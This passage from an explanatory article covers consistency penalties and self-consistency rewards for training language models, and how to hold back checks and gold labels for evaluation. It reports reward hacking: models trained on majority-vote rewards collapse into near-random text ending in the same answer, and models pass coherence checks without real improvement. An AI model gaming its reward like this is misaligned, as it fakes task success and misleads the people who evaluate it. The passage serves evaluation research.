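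The penalty for choices tests whether some fixed set of preferences could explain what a model buys. Suppose a model has £10 a week to spend on apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and it buys two apples and four pears. In the second week, the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two pears. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £8, so the model rejected a cheaper basket that it chose at other prices. No fixed preferences can explain both choices if more fruit is always better.

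The penalty depends on how far we would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. If we treat a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, neither £8 basket counts as a rejected alternative. The consistency index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A third penalty applies similar reasoning to investments with uncertain returns, where one set of probabilities and one set of preferences must explain all the choices.

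These penalties rest on theorems that work in both directions. Any model with coherent beliefs or preferences passes, and for any model that passes, some coherent beliefs or preferences would explain its answers. No further test of the same answers could then show them to be incoherent. (The choice index can miss violations when a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews shows that choosing prices at random avoids this.)

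The paper contains no training experiments. Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough, because a coherent model may have terrible beliefs or goals. A model can also get a perfect score without weighing its options, for example by always spending its whole budget on apples. Andrews therefore recommends using the penalties alongside other training signals. Training for accuracy may also improve coherence. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues in which training on forecast outcomes reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training didn't target consistency.

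### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Researchers have already trained language models for a simpler kind of consistency. They ask a model the same question many times, treat its most common answer as correct and reward every answer that matches. This reward is based on the rule that two different answers can't both be right, which holds for mathematics problems with a single right answer.

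This training can improve accuracy at first. Suppose a model gets one question right 45% of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, while on another question these figures are reversed. With enough attempts, the most common answer will nearly always be right on the first question and wrong on the second. If training makes the model always give the most common answer, its average accuracy rises from 37.5% to 50%, but it is now always wrong on the second question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this kind of reward drives the model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

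Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the method by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem, and measuring its accuracy on other competition problems. With two of the training sets, the model's best accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained with gold labels. With the third, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked at 75% of the gold-trained model's final level after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed.

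The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. The model had started to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. A model whose answers all match gets the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues also saw a collapse on one of the other sets when they trained for longer.

Other experiments have found similar or milder failures. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with itself quickly reached its maximum on a set of competition problems, and accuracy then levelled off around step 125. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a smaller model answered 64 ten-option questions with single letters and mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

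### Why wrong majorities sometimes do little harm

This training works surprisingly well, given that a wrong majority can teach the model a wrong answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect on a single question matters less than the combined effect of many, because each training step changes parameters that the model uses for every question. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the right labels reinforce each other.

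To test this, they compared the direction in which different labels would change a model with the direction in which gold labels would change it. In the table, 1 means the directions are the same on average, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they are partly opposite. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Source of rewards | Wrong rewards | Similarity to gold |
|---|---|---|
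| Majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Gold labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold labels with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold labels with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

To create the length-dependent errors, the researchers reversed the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. These errors add up because they all push the model towards short answers. Shared errors cause most of the harm, as they do when judging by agreement between witnesses or classifiers. A misconception that affects many questions would be a shared error.

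Even so, gold labels produced a better model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on single attempts rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with gold labels. The gap was larger for the majority answer over 64 attempts, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with gold labels. Training on majority labels mostly made individual answers match what the model would already have chosen by vote. The runs were too short to show whether a collapse would follow.

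The result also depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewards based on a model's own outputs helped Qwen models on mathematics and science, where they had strong earlier training, but did not help Llama models. A small Llama model did improve after the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text and examples of step-by-step reasoning.

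Some newer methods make the reward harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses agreement between a model's answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it, and accuracy stayed stable in experiments where ordinary majority-vote training collapsed. But a model that gives the same answer to everything would also pass this check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another method that intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the vote, and notes that rewards of this kind still depend on the model's own answers.

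### Keeping rules and labels for testing

A developer who trains on some rules should reserve rules of a different kind for testing, because a model trained on negation may pass negation checks on new questions without improving in any other way. ArbitrageForecaster's gains on negation and paraphrase would have looked like general progress if Paleka and colleagues hadn't also run their other checks. The reserved rules should also come from a separate source, unlike the test facts in the stomach bacteria study, which came from the same procedure as the training targets.

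Evaluators can also write new checks after training has finished. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write checks that it expects the model to fail. *HydroTuring* (2026) provides physical tests for existing river models. An LSTM for flood forecasting passed five of the 11 tests that could be run on it. In one of the tests it failed, its predicted runoff fell too little when warming increased evaporation. Another 26 tests couldn't be run because they need outputs that the model doesn't produce. If a developer then trains the model to pass the new tests, the evaluator will need to write others.

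New rules can't reveal a model that is consistently wrong, so the evaluator also needs fresh gold labels after each change. In the copied-answers example, the accuracy of passing answers fell from 88% to 78%. With 200 new labels, the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points, just small enough to detect the 10-point drop. Detecting a smaller drop would require more labels.

Gold labels can also help a developer decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues recommend a small labelled set for this, so that the developer can keep a version saved before the collapse. But that version's score on the same labels will overstate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 200 labels and keeps the best. If all 20 are really 78% accurate and their scores vary independently, the best score will be about 83% on average. Versions from one training run usually share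 many mistakes, so the overstatement should be smaller in practice. The evaluator still needs separate labels to measure the final model's accuracy.
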